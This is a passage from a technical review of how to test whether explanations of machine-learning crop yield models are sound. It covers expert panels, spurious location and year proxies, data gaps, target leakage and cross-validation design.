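| Irrigated area | Positive | Negative for total irrigated area; experts accepted this after discussion | Negative for irrigated maize area; experts found it hard to understand |
| Elevation | Negative | Negative; some experts objected, then found a reason | Positive; experts found it hard to understand |
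| Simulated biomass | Positive from the vegetative period | Positive at flowering and grain formation; most experts agreed | Very small, and unclear until grain formation |
| Temperature | Negative if very low early or very high from flowering | High temperatures negative early and positive from flowering; some experts agreed | Mixed and close to zero |
| Rain minus evaporation | Positive all season | Negative early, positive from flowering; experts agreed | Mostly positive but close to zero |
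| Soil moisture | Positive all season | Positive but small; experts expected more | Negative; experts found it hard to understand |

The biomass result for wheat is less impressive than it looks. Biomass is a symptom of how well the crop is growing, and here it came from WOFOST, a simulation that already contains equations for crop growth. A network that just passed WOFOST's estimate on to its forecast would get the same approval.

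Neither crop's network captured damage from extreme heat. In wheat, high temperatures around flowering and during grain formation even raised the forecast. Some experts defended this, saying that French temperatures may be close to ideal for the crop. Paudel and colleagues attribute it to the rarity of extreme heat, which gave the networks few examples to learn from. The inputs also stopped 60 days before harvest, so the networks had no data on later heat. And since the inputs included no direct measure of sunlight, warm weather around flowering may have served as a proxy for sunny weather, which does raise grain number.

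For maize, the networks' forecasts were not significantly better than a straight line through the previous five yields. *Machine learning for large-scale crop yield forecasting* (Paudel, 2023), the doctoral thesis that includes this study, gives p-values of 0.396 for French maize and 0.007 for French wheat. The test compared signed errors (predicted minus reported yield), so it would show no difference between a model that is always wrong by 1 t/ha and one that is always wrong by 0.1 t/ha, as long as each overpredicts and underpredicts equally often. The maize networks had a somewhat lower average error than the trend line.

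Still, the tiny seasonal scores also suggest the maize networks learned little about weather. If so, the experts were right to find the networks' explanations unclear. The team's conclusion that explanations make more sense when forecasts are accurate is reasonable, but the ratings cover only two crops in one country. Even the wheat forecasts, which were close to reported yields in most test years, missed the 2016 crop failure.

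### Irrigation that appears to lower wheat yields

The experts expected irrigation to raise wheat yields, but the wheat networks lowered their forecasts for regions with a large irrigated area. In the discussion, the experts agreed that this was because irrigated land in France is concentrated in the south, where average wheat yields are low.

For example, suppose a northern region irrigates 2,000 hectares and averages 7.5 t/ha of wheat, while a southern one irrigates 40,000 hectares and averages 5.5 t/ha. A straight line through these two points falls by about 0.05 t/ha for every 1,000 irrigated hectares. If northern farmers then installed sprinklers on another 10,000 hectares of potatoes, their wheat yield would barely change, but the line would lower the forecast by about 0.5 t/ha. The same line would rank regions in the wrong order in a dry country where the irrigated regions have the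 highest wheat yields.

The networks had little chance of learning what irrigation does to wheat. The data had only one figure for each region's irrigated area, used for all years, so they allowed comparisons between regions but didn't show what happens when a region irrigates more. Total irrigated area also includes land under other crops. The area of irrigated cereals, a closer measure of irrigated wheat, did have the expected positive effect.

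The experts' reason makes it believable that the networks use irrigation this way. But it also means that total irrigated area is a stand-in for the south, so the negative score reflects where irrigated land is rather than how water affects wheat. That may not harm forecasts for French regions while farming there stays the same. It would mislead a ministry that wanted to know what new irrigation would achieve, or anyone who used the model in another country. The score should therefore count as a mismatch with a known cause.

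The experts explained two other wheat results in a similar way. Some had objected to the positive effect of field size but then linked it to higher yields in the north. They attributed the negative effect of elevation to soils that hold less water at higher altitudes. This kind of reasoning did not work for maize. Southern zones had higher average maize yields, so irrigated area should have had a positive score whether it reflected water or location, but its score was negative. One expert suggested that modelling irrigated and rainfed maize together had confused the result.

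The experts' judgments depended partly on whether they could think of a geographical reason for a result. An agronomist who knew French farming less well might have rejected the wheat result, and one who knew more about maize might have found a reason to accept the maize result, but neither judgment would change what the model predicts in a new region.

### How binding the experts' answers were

The team recorded the experts' expectations in a survey beforehand, but relied on their opinions of the plots to reach a verdict because, according to Paudel, numerical comparisons between the experts' scores and the networks' scores were hard to interpret. The experts could therefore approve a result that contradicted their own survey answers. They had expected rain minus evaporation to help wheat all season, but accepted a negative effect early in the season once they saw it.

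Paudel and colleagues count this as a relationship the networks found that the experts had not expected. They may be right, since waterlogging can harm a young crop. But if experts accept such results, their approval is weaker evidence that a model is sound. Suppose a sound model meets an expectation 80% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. A match then raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 73%. If the experts find a reason to accept half of all mismatches, the approval rates become 90% and 65%, and approval raises the probability to only 58%.

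The team also used the survey to choose the networks' seasonal inputs, keeping those the experts considered important, so no network could assign high importance to an input that the experts had dismissed. The original survey left out leaf area and rain, which the team added later at the experts' suggestion. Leaf area became the only biomass input for maize whose importance most of the experts accepted.

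With only four raters, many majorities could arise by chance across dozens of inputs and periods. If each rater chose "agree" or "disagree" by tossing a coin, at least three would choose "agree" 31% of the time. The experts also sometimes disagreed with each other beforehand. For the effect of the soil's capacity to hold water on maize yield, they gave scores of −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The average of 0.5 doesn't show that one of them expected a negative effect.

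The experts were also not independent of the study. The acknowledgements name all five, and two of them, Allard de Wit and Hendrik Boogaard, co-wrote the paper, so at least one of the four raters must have been a co-author. De Wit and Boogaard also co-wrote a history of WOFOST, the model that produced several of the inputs, and two other experts produce forecasts at the JRC with the system that supplied the data. None of the five helped design the networks or choose the attribution method. Their familiarity with the data let them read the plots without much training, but people who build yield models from the same inputs may share assumptions that an outside agronomist would question.

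The biggest gap is that nobody showed the experts explanations from a deliberately flawed model as a control, so we don't know how often they would have approved one. Their doubts about maize show that they did not approve everything, but scores close to zero are easy to doubt. A flawed model can produce much more convincing scores. *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield* (2025) reports credible-looking SHAP scores from German models that predicted later years poorly.

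Paudel and colleagues acknowledge that a robust test would need more than a survey. For example, people could try to pick out the attributions that belong to a given input and prediction. The team chose a survey because it was simpler, while such tests need many participants and a lot of the experts' time.

### Crop scientists and language models as judges

The closest recent study used a larger panel and blind ratings but addressed a different question. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (2025), Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on three years of rice yields from 28 fields on one Japanese farm. They gave a plot of its SHAP scores to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote advice for farmers. In ten further rounds, Claude wrote code for additional analyses and used the results to revise its advice.

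Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including clarity, practicality and credibility as crop science. They saw the versions in random order, without knowing which round each came from. The average score rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 for round 3, then fell to 2.64 for round 10. The later versions were longer and included more and more advice about costs, although the data contained no economic information.

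These ratings show which advice crop scientists preferred, not whether the yield model was sound. The first version of the advice was to plant varieties that would avoid heat stress at flowering. The round 3 version was to keep daily maximum temperatures above 25 °C for the first 40 days after transplanting. A precise threshold is more useful if it is right, but this one came from 66 field-years on one farm. With only three seasons, the temperature scores may partly identify the year. The crop scientists could judge whether the advice sounded reasonable, but their ratings did not test whether the threshold held elsewhere.

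Fourteen language models from five companies scored the same texts. On every criterion they gave higher scores than the crop scientists did, by 1.4 to 2.3 points on average. However, they ranked the versions in a similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 for credibility as crop science. With only 11 versions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.37 to 0.99.

Individual language models differed widely in how closely they matched the crop scientists. For each of the seven criteria and for the average, the team compared the round that each model scored highest with the crop scientists' favourite. The best judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, chose a round within one of the scientists' favourite in seven of the eight comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so in only one. Newer models may do better, but Yamaguchi and colleagues sensibly recommend first checking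 several judges against human experts and excluding models from the same family as the one that wrote the text. Language models might help to rank explanations from real and flawed yield models, but with a fixed pass mark, too many explanations from flawed models would probably pass.

A team can also collect expectations from a language model in advance. *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026), which does not concern agriculture, gives instructions for a language model to score each feature's importance from 0.1 to 1.0, based on the feature names and the prediction task. For crop yield, the instructions would also need to request the sign of each feature's effect and the relevant growth stage. The answers would not be fully independent, because the language model may have been trained on studies of the same crop and region. In the paper, the scores also serve as prior information for the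 statistical model. A team that used the scores this way could not then cite the model's agreement with them as a test.

Many modellers still compare their models' explanations with crop science themselves, as in *UniCrop*. *AgroSense 2.0* (2026) describes a model that recommends which crop to grow. For cotton, the model relied on nitrogen and potassium, where agronomists would usually stress warmth and soil acidity. The paper leaves this mismatch for experts to review later, but treats the overall pattern as confirmation that the model has learned agronomically meaningful relationships. Experts should also review the matches before they are treated as confirmation.

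### A protocol for a panel

The following procedure keeps the advance survey of Paudel and colleagues but makes its answers binding and adds a control.

1. Recruit agronomists who had no part in building the model or its data, including some who know farming in the region. If experts are needed to choose the inputs, ask a different group.
2. Question each expert alone. For every input and growth stage, ask for the sign of the effect and its rough size compared with a normal season. For static inputs, ask separately how regions with high and low values differ and what would happen if the value changed in one region. For irrigation and French wheat, the two answers would have had opposite signs.
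3. Store the answers with a date before anyone computes attributions. Drop inputs on which the experts disagree about the sign, and set a pass mark. If ten expectations remain, a model that guessed signs at random would get at least nine right about 1% of the time. Count correlated inputs, such as heat and dry air, as one expectation.
4. Train several flawed models alongside the real one. Some could learn from harvests exchanged between regions, and others could include a number that identifies the region. Compute all attributions in the same way, and test whether they are faithful.
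5. Compare every model with the stored answers and report all the results. If the flawed models pass as well, the expectations are too loose.
6. Show the experts pairs of explanations, one from a real model and one from a flawed model, without labels or accuracy figures, and ask which model is sound. Experts with similar training may make the same mistakes, so count the majority's choice as a single answer. A panel that guessed would get five pairs right about 3% of the time.
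7. Hold the discussion last, and keep the original answers next to any revised ones. Turn each new reason into a prediction. If irrigated area merely stands for the south, its negative effect should shrink or disappear in a model trained only on southern regions. Until someone has tested that, the result stays on the list of mismatches.

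## Finding spurious correlations in satellite and yield data

In France, a yield model could use irrigated area as a proxy for the south, because irrigated land and low wheat yields occur in the same places. Similar coincidences can enter a model through its images, weather records, yield figures or gaps in its data, and they need different checks. For example, testing a model on whole years left out of its training does not reveal whether an input identifies the farm.

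### Soil brightness in two regions

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of wheat fields from two regions. Northern fields average 8 t/ha, and their bare soil has a brightness of about 0.2, meaning that it reflects 20% of the light. Southern fields average 5 t/ha with a brightness of about 0.3. Within each region, yields have a standard deviation of 0.5 t/ha and are unrelated to brightness. A straight line through all the fields is:

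predicted yield = 14 − 30 × brightness

The model predicts 8 t/ha for the north and 5 t/ha for the south. Each regional average is 1.5 t/ha from the overall mean of 6.5, so the variance between regions is 1.5² = 2.25, and the variance within them is 0.5² = 0.25. R² is therefore 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.25) = 0.90, even though brightness explains none of the variation in yield within either region.

Suppose a new region also has a brightness of 0.3, but its fields yield 8 t/ha. The line predicts 5 t/ha. The line's past errors would lead a user to expect this prediction to be within about 1 t/ha of the true yield, but it is 3 t/ha too low.

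An explanation of the model would not reveal that the correlation is spurious. With the average brightness of 0.25 as the baseline, brightness has a Shapley value of about +1.5 t/ha in the north and −1.5 t/ha in the south. These scores are faithful to the model, and an agronomist could also find them plausible because pale soils often contain little organic matter.

To check for this, an analyst can subtract each region's averages from brightness and yield, then fit the line again. R² drops from 0.90 to zero. But the check can miss a real effect if brightness hardly varies within a region. If the slope of −30 were real and brightness had a standard deviation of 0.01 within each region, the within-region R² would be 0.36, which a few dozen fields would be enough to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.002, R² would be 0.014, and detecting the effect reliably would take more than 500 fields.

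### Inputs that identify a place

Satellite data can reveal a location even when the ground looks similar everywhere. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, tested this on 284 European solar farms, chosen because the panels are similar across countries. A simple model predicted each farm's coordinates from the 13 bands of one Sentinel-2 pixel, with a mean error of 392 km. Random guesses within the range of the training farms missed by 1,350 km. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat here, because 231 of the farms are in Spain and a model that always guessed central Spain would also do well.

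The error fell to 180 km with AlphaEarth, which condenses a year of satellite images into 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026) found that corn models trained on these numbers in the eastern US Corn Belt explained almost none of the variation in yield in the western part (an R² of 0.02, compared with 0.66 for models using conventional satellite and weather features).

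Soil maps can identify a location more directly. The maps that Najjar and colleagues used have a resolution of 250 metres, so one soil value covers about 625 Sentinel-2 pixels, and a 30-hectare field contains only about five soil cells. Few distant fields will share the same combination of acidity, organic carbon and other properties, but neighbouring fields can fall in the same cell. A model can then apply what it learned about a training field to a neighbouring test field.

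A label that identifies a location adds more accuracy when yields differ more between places. Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, examined wheat yields from 36 districts over 13 seasons. The district alone explained 85% of the variance and the season alone 7%. Predicting each held-out season from a district's average in the other seasons gave an R² of 0.83. Any input that identifies the district could therefore make a model look very accurate, even on seasons excluded from its training data.

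*Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (Adjei, 2026) compares nine combinations of inputs and algorithms on 6,404 maize yields from five African countries. Average yields ranged from 1.3 t/ha in Nigeria to 4.0 t/ha in Rwanda. The best combination had an R² of 0.30 when random fields were held out, but the published averages and standard deviations imply that a model given only the country would have an R² of about 0.27. All nine combinations had a negative R² on countries missing from the training data. Most of their apparent skill could therefore have come from distinguishing between countries, though they may also have learned something about maize.

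When a model uses its inputs to identify the place, an explanation usually shows high importance for soil, elevation or images from before sowing. To check for this, an analyst can train a second model on only the place name and see how much the real inputs add. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) includes this check for crop types in the United States. A model given only the county scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the test fields were chosen at random, so the study bases its main conclusions on tests in counties held out of training.

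### Portraits that predict soil carbon

Wadoux, Samuel-Rosa and colleagues (2019), in *A note on knowledge discovery and machine learning in digital soil mapping*, showed that the inputs need not have any connection with the land. They cut a map of topsoil organic carbon to the shape of the ancient continent Pangaea and tried to predict the carbon from 41 portrait photographs, mostly of soil scientists. They converted each photograph to one shade per pixel and stretched it over the map.

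A random forest was trained on 500 random points and used to predict the values at 1,000 others. Its predictions had a concordance of 0.67 with the true values, where 1 is perfect agreement, and an average error close to zero. Concordance on the training points was 0.65, so overfitting in the usual sense did not explain the result. The team compare this accuracy with that of existing soil maps. The portrait of the soil scientist Alex McBratney was the best predictor when they ranked the inputs by importance, as they would in a real study.

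The portraits could predict carbon because shades change gradually across a face. Together, the 41 portraits gave each point a combination of shades shared mainly by nearby points, which also had similar carbon. Because the test points lay among the training points, the forest could use these shades to predict a test point's carbon from its neighbours. It would probably have failed on a separate part of the map, where the same shades would have gone with different amounts of carbon.

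Wadoux and colleagues credit a 2018 study by Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi, in which paintings predicted where species live. They conclude that importance scores can suggest hypotheses about soil but not confirm them. They also recommend that modellers choose inputs with a known link to soil formation. But as Sweet and colleagues point out, a spurious relationship is hard to notice when every input could plausibly matter.

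Sweet and colleagues therefore included decoys, weather variables that a crop model never uses, in a later test. They took maize yields from two process-based crop models and gave their selection method ten weather variables to choose from. Air pressure and humidity were decoys for both models. For each crop model, the method consistently chose only variables that the model used.

The same idea works with real harvests. An analyst can add several invented maps to the inputs and compare their importance with that of elevation or soil. The invented maps should vary about as smoothly across the landscape as the real inputs do. Pure noise can't identify a location, so a real input could outscore it just by doing so. If elevation scores no higher than the invented maps, its score is no evidence that terrain affects yield.

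### Swapping coordinates

An analyst can test directly whether a model relies on location if the model receives location as a separate input. Basile, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantizing Space and Time* for a network that generates hourly temperatures around the date of a Sentinel-2 image. They had built the network from an earlier one trained on coordinates as well as images, and they wanted to know whether it was using the coordinates as a shortcut.

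They first generated temperatures for an image with its true coordinates and measured the mean squared error against weather records. Then they kept the image, replaced its coordinates with those of another image, and measured the error again:

Δ = error with false coordinates − error with true coordinates

They repeated the swap with 50 false locations for each of 200 images, averaged Δ for each image, and then averaged over the images. A large positive average means the network relies on the coordinates. They recalculated the average on many random resamples of the data to get a 95% confidence interval, which ran from −0.16 to 4.31. Because the interval includes zero, they report no significant evidence that the network uses the coordinates.

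That result is weaker than it sounds, because nearly the whole interval is positive. The network's mean squared errors for daily temperatures were between 20 and 26. If its hourly errors are similar, the test cannot rule out an increase of about a fifth (4.3). Swapping coordinates also leaves the image unchanged, and Basile and colleagues suggest that the network infers from the image where and when the satellite took it. They also trained the network to predict US crop yields but report the swap only for temperature.

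The analyst can swap soil, elevation or any other suspected label between fields. In the two-region example, giving a northern field the brightness of a southern one lowers its predicted yield from 8 to 5 t/ha and raises the mean squared error from 0.25 to 9.25, so Δ is 9. Swapping brightness between two fields in the same region changes almost nothing. This suggests that the model mainly uses brightness to tell the regions apart. But a real driver of yield that differs only between regions would give the same pattern, so the swap can show what the model relies on but can't establish whether the relationship is spurious.

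### Inputs that identify the year

A dataset can contain 100,000 fields and still cover only eight seasons. Suppose four of those seasons were good and four were bad. There are 70 ways to choose four seasons out of eight, so a weather feature with no effect on yield has a 2 in 70 chance of separating the good seasons from the bad ones perfectly, either by being higher in all the good ones or lower in all of them. Among 100 such features that are independent of each other, the chance that at least one does so is about 94%. Adding more fields from the same eight seasons doesn't reduce that chance.

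A yield model may use weather in a narrow window, such as rain in late April, only to identify the year. This is hard to spot in an explanation because an agronomist can usually think of a reason why that weather would affect yield. To test for it, the analyst can swap the weather between years, for example by giving every 2019 field its 2016 weather, and retrain the model. The swapped weather is wrong but still identifies the year. If the retrained model predicts randomly held-out fields as well as before, its accuracy on those fields is not evidence that it has learned how weather affects yield. Holding out whole years is a more direct test, because identifying 2019 doesn't help a model that wasn't trained on any data from 2019.

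Inputs that change steadily over time can pass even that test, because a model can estimate a missing year from the years on either side. Asif and colleagues found an example in a public table of Pakistani wheat and maize yields. Its figure for national pesticide use falls by exactly 989.2 tonnes every year from 2001 to 2013, ending below one tonne. Real use is unlikely to fall by the same amount every year, so someone probably filled in the values.

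The team had trained XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. By permutation importance, the model relied on pesticide use, soil nitrogen and, slightly, temperature. The nitrogen column only identified the crop, because it had one value for all wheat and another for all maize, and the pesticide column acted as a proxy for time, even though an agronomist could accept that list of predictors. The importance scores had no sign, so they also did not show that yields rose as recorded pesticide use fell to almost nothing.

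Asif and colleagues then tested whether pesticide use predicted yields better than the calendar year did. They fitted a straight line to each crop's yields over time and trained a random forest to predict the remaining variation. When they held out one year at a time, pesticide use reduced the error by 0.085 t/ha and the calendar year reduced it by nearly as much, 0.070, while temperature reduced it by only 0.001. They repeated the test on figures for 1990 to 2024 from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which marks 27 of its 35 pesticide values as imputed. The gain from pesticide use shrank to 0.021 t/ha, with a confidence interval that included zero.

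### Yields that rise over time

The year is a useful input to a yield model largely because yields have risen for decades. Shahhosseini, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Coupling Machine Learning and Crop Modeling Improves Crop Yield Prediction*, assembled nearly 600 inputs for corn in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa from 1984 to 2018. None could explain the upward trend, which they attribute to better varieties, management and equipment.

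If a model has no input for progress in breeding, it can attribute the resulting yield gains to any other input that rises at the same time. Suppose new varieties add 0.05 t/ha a year to wheat yields while atmospheric carbon dioxide rises by 2.5 parts per million (ppm) a year. The model could then attribute 0.02 t/ha to each ppm. An agronomist would find the sign plausible, because carbon dioxide does help wheat grow, but the size of the effect would include all the gains from breeding.

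A straight trend line for each crop shows how much of a model's accuracy could come from the trend. In the Pakistani table, these lines had a typical error of 0.24 t/ha on held-out years, while models with pesticide, temperature and soil data but no calendar year had errors of 0.59 to 0.74 t/ha. In the longer FAO table, the lines' error was 0.29 t/ha and the models' errors were 0.84 to 1.06 t/ha. Asif and colleagues note that this does not show weather to be unimportant, since a national annual temperature poorly describes a growing season in Punjab.

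One remedy is to add the trend to the model's inputs. Shahhosseini and colleagues did this by fitting a line to each location's yields and using its value for each year as an input, so that the trend can appear separately from the weather in an explanation. They fitted the lines to the training years only and extended them to the test year. A line fitted to all years would have been based partly on the yields that the model was supposed to predict. Another option is to subtract the trend from the yields, but this can cause the bias that Hu and colleagues describe if climate contributed to the trend.

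### Padding and cloud gaps

A model can also learn from missing data. Satellite series have gaps, and most models need a value in every position, so researchers fill the gaps. A model can learn to recognise these fillers, just as it learns from real reflectance. *Pixel-wise Agricultural Image Time Series Classification* (2023) puts zeros on missing dates and adds a mask, a second series with 1 for dates that have an image and 0 for dates that don't. Najjar and colleagues put −1 in months outside the growing season. Adjei filled gaps with the median of the training data, or with zero when a feature had no values.

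The number of padded months shows how long the crop was in the ground, and so whether the farmer sowed early or late. Gaps also depend on location. Sentinel-2's orbits overlap more towards the poles, so fields at high latitudes get more passes, and cloud cover varies by season and region. *A Joint Learning Framework with Feature Reconstruction and Prediction* (Wang, Belgiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the Sentinel-2 data for north-eastern Hunan, China, are missing in summer and autumn, compared with 15% in winter and spring. The arrangement of gaps matters too, because scattered gaps and one long gap can remove the same number of observations but affect different parts of the series (*The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, 2026).

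Wang and colleagues, who map cropland and crop types rather than yields, warn that a model trained on incomplete series can learn to link the pattern of gaps with what it is meant to predict. An explanation may not reveal this. Padded months score zero when the baseline has the same padding, even if the model uses the number of padded months to recognise late sowing. With an average baseline, the credit may go to the month with the gap, and a score for June looks the same whether it comes from a green canopy or a missing image.

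The best check is to train a model on the mask alone. If it predicts yield well, the gaps contain information that the full model could be using. That information may be legitimate, because cloud before flowering and late sowing can both lower yield. The analyst should therefore repeat the test within one region and among fields with similar sowing dates. The mask should still predict yield there if cloud affects yield by reducing light, but not if the mask only indicates latitude.

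### Errors in crop masks

County yield models usually average satellite data over the pixels that a map, called a crop mask, labels as the crop being modeled. Crop masks contain errors. Suppose maize has an NDVI of 0.80 everywhere and the grass around it has 0.60. In a flat county with large fields, 95% of the pixels labeled as maize are maize, so the average NDVI is 0.79. In a hilly county with small fields, only 70% are, so the average is 0.74. If maize also yields less in the hills, a model will associate lower NDVI with lower yield, even though the maize has the same NDVI in both counties.

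The resulting explanation would seem plausible, because it shows that a greener canopy in midsummer raises the forecast. An error would be easier to notice if the model gave high importance to a period when the crop is not in the ground. In a maize model, for example, strong greenness in early April may come from winter wheat mislabeled as maize in the mask. The analyst can test for mask errors by keeping only pixels well inside large fields and checking whether the relationship between NDVI and yield weakens. Deliberately adding errors to the mask also shows how sensitive the attributions are to them.

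The yield figures can have a similar problem. Most US counties do not report irrigated and rainfed maize separately, so Sweet and colleagues used a map of crop areas to select counties where maize is mainly rainfed. In most of these counties, the reported average still includes any irrigated fields. Including them would make rainfed maize seem less sensitive to drought than it is.

### Inputs that contain the yield

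The most damaging errors come from target leakage, where the inputs already contain the answer. This can happen when the yield data come from a model. *Precrop Payoffs* (2025) discusses US yield maps that an earlier team estimated from satellite images, weather and county yields. Compared with measured yields, the maps have an R² of 0.48 for corn, 0.39 for winter wheat and 0.32 for soybean. A new model trained on the soybean map with the same images could reproduce the map almost perfectly but still explain only about a third of the variation in real yields, and its attributions would describe how the earlier team made the map.

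Duplicate rows can also leak test data into the training data. The Pakistani table had 414 rows but only 46 different yields, because after it was merged with a file that held nine temperatures per year, each yield appeared nine times. A random split put copies of the same harvest in both the training and the test data, and XGBoost reached an R² of 0.994. When Asif and colleagues held out whole years instead, R² fell to −0.20. With the copies removed, a random split gave 0.54. Counting the distinct yields takes one line of code and would have revealed the duplication.

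Fofanah (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?*, gives an unusually open account of target leakage in a study of national rice yields in Sierra Leone from 2000 to 2024. An early version of the model reached an R² of 0.96, using crop statistics from the same year and a random split between training and test years. One input was the FAO's combined figure for cereals. Because rice makes up 87 to 93% of the country's cereal production, this figure had a correlation of 0.998 with rice yield, the model's target. Another input, rice production per hectare, was the same quantity as yield. An explanation that gave cereals the highest score would have been faithful to the model and perhaps also plausible, since a good year for cereals is usually a good year for rice.

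Fofanah then excluded all crop data from the year being forecast and added a check to the code that stops the program if it finds any. This left 35 features from earlier harvests, the rice yields of previous years, and satellite-based rainfall and temperature for the growing season. Fofanah trained the models on data from 2000–2017 to predict 2018, then on data from 2000–2018 to predict 2019, and so on up to 2024, and compared them with two simple rules. Repeating the previous year's yield gave a typical error (the root mean squared error) of 428 kg/ha, and averaging the previous three years gave 525 kg/ha. The table shows the models' errors in kg/ha.

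| Inputs | XGBoost | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate only | 284 | 307 | 384 | 370 |
| Crop statistics and climate | 458 | 456 | 440 | not tested |
| Crop statistics only | 529 | 536 | 469 | not tested |

None of the models that used crop statistics beat the rule of repeating last year's yield, but all four that used only climate data did. Adding the crop statistics to the climate data made every model worse, probably because there were so many features and so few years. The best climate model had an R² of 0.54, well below the original 0.96.

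Even this surviving result depends on two years, 2019 and 2023. In 2018 the rice yield collapsed to 786 kg/ha, which Fofanah attributes to the after-effects of Ebola, scarce fertiliser and a smaller planted area rather than to the weather. The climate model was off by 606 kg/ha that year and the simple rule by 364. The rule then predicted the same low yield for 2019, when yields recovered, and was off by 789, while the climate model was off by 171. In 2023, when yields fell back from a record, the rule was off by 601 and the climate model by 33. The published figures imply that the two were equally good over the other four years, with typical errors of about 200 kg/ha.

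Both of those years are weak evidence that the model has learned how rain affects rice. In 2019, the rule failed because of a collapse that had little to do with weather, and the 25-year average of 1,441 kg/ha would have been only 133 kg/ha off. The 2023 yield is an FAO estimate, not an official figure. If the FAO considered the weather when making it, the yield being predicted again contains some of the model's input. Fofanah's list of predictors also includes a year trend and markers for the Ebola and Covid years. If the climate models used them, part of the gain may come from these predictors rather than from weather. In the models' favour, the long-run average would have missed the record 2022 harvest by 669 kg/ha, so neither simple rule works in every year.

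Fofanah computed SHAP scores for the best climate model after retraining it on all 25 years. Rain in May and June, when farmers plant and the crop establishes itself, had the most influence, followed by total rain from May to October. This is agronomically reasonable for a crop without irrigation, and Fofanah recommends that the government use early rainfall to start warning of poor harvests in July. But the record yields of 2020 to 2022 came in years with below-average rain, and the scores come from a model trained on every harvest in the series. It would be fairer to compute the scores for each of the seven models that made a forecast and check whether May and June rain ranks first every time.

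## Trying the test where the right answer is known

Nobody knows whether early rain was the main cause of Sierra Leone's good and bad rice harvests, so there is no known answer to check Fofanah's SHAP scores against. Process-based crop models can provide cases where the answer is known. Researchers run such a model on daily weather to get a yield for each place and year, then train a machine-learning model to predict those simulated yields. If the crop model doesn't use air pressure as an input, air pressure cannot have caused any of its yields. An explanation that ranks air pressure highly may be faithful to the machine-learning model, but it is wrong about the cause, even if an agronomist could find a plausible reason for it.

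With simulated harvests, an analyst can also replace some of the guesses in Bayes' rule with counts. The analyst could train 100 models on the simulated harvests and 100 more on the same harvests swapped between places. If 90 models trained on the correct harvests and 30 trained on the swapped ones match an expectation, a match triples the odds that a model is sound.

### One forest, six ways of testing it

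Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, used simulated yields to test whether explanations depend on how researchers split their data. They took worldwide yields of rainfed maize from LPJmL, a process-based model that calculates photosynthesis, respiration and water supply from daily weather. They subtracted a smooth trend from the yields at each place, so the target was how far a harvest was above or below normal there.

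The inputs were 37 climate features. Thirty were monthly averages of rain, temperature and solar radiation, starting three months before sowing. The other seven described extremes during the season, such as the number of frost days. The team set aside the last six years and two regions on different continents. That left about 1.5 million records, each for one place and year.

They trained random forests with cross-validation, dividing the data into 20 parts, or folds, in six different ways. For each division, they calculated a feature's permutation importance as the fall in R² after shuffling its values within the test fold. The importance of one feature, solar radiation three months before sowing, depended heavily on how they divided the data.

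| How the team drew the folds | What a test fold contains | Importance of radiation three months before sowing |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Records from all places and years | High, fifth of 37 features |
| By year | A few consecutive years | High |
| By latitude | One band of latitudes | Low |
| By location | One cluster of neighbouring places | Low |
| By location and year | Neighbouring places in nearby years | Low |
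| By climate | Records with similar values of the 37 features | Low, in the bottom third |

With random folds, R² was 0.82. After retraining on all 1.5 million records, the forest reached only 0.57 in the two new regions, 0.43 in the new years and 0.40 where both were new. With yields from a second process-based model, pDSSAT, R² fell similarly, from 0.62 for random folds to 0.25 for new regions and years. Random folds are too easy because places about 50 km apart have much the same weather in the same year, so most test records have a near copy in the training data. The other five designs all gave lower estimates than random folds.

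### Sunlight before there is a crop

In all six designs, rain in the second and third months after sowing was important, as was radiation in the third month, while frost days mattered little. But with random folds, radiation three months before sowing ranked above radiation in any month when maize was in the field. With climate folds, radiation in the third month after sowing ranked fifth instead.

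Sunlight before sowing is unlikely to drive yield in LPJmL. No maize is growing yet to use it, so it can affect yield only by drying or warming the soil. Weather before sowing can also change the nutrients in real soil, but this version of LPJmL does not simulate nitrogen. Sweet and colleagues therefore judged the climate-fold ranking more plausible.

They also removed that month's radiation, temperature and rain and trained new forests. R² fell slightly on the training data and rose slightly for the new regions and years. The small fall proves little, because radiation two months before sowing carries much of the same information. The rise is better evidence that the features were misleading, but it was small and came from two regions and six years. Rerunning LPJmL with average sunlight in that month would directly test whether yields change.

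The forests barely differed between designs. Any two shared most of their training data, and their internal importance scores, which do not depend on the test data, were nearly identical. An agronomist who expected sunlight to matter most during crop growth would have rejected the forest based on the random-fold scores but accepted almost the same forest based on the climate-fold scores.

### Competing accounts of the change

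Impossible weather created by shuffling does not seem to explain the difference. Shuffling can produce, for example, a season with frost days but a lowest temperature well above freezing. Shuffling within a climate fold mostly avoids this, because the records are alike. To test whether impossible weather was the cause, the team shuffled each feature only within climate clusters but measured the loss of accuracy using random folds. The importance scores stayed close to the original random-fold scores.

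Their second explanation is that, with climate folds, the forest has to predict for climates missing from its training data. Suppose early radiation raises R² from 0.78 to 0.82 in familiar climates, by helping the forest match a record to similar ones in its training data, but adds nothing in unfamiliar climates. Its importance would then be 0.04 with random folds and zero with climate folds.

The team also suggest that early radiation may help predict yields across the world but not within one climate. Their shuffling experiment seems to count against this too, although they do not say so. The replacement values came from the same climate cluster, yet accuracy still fell about as much as before.

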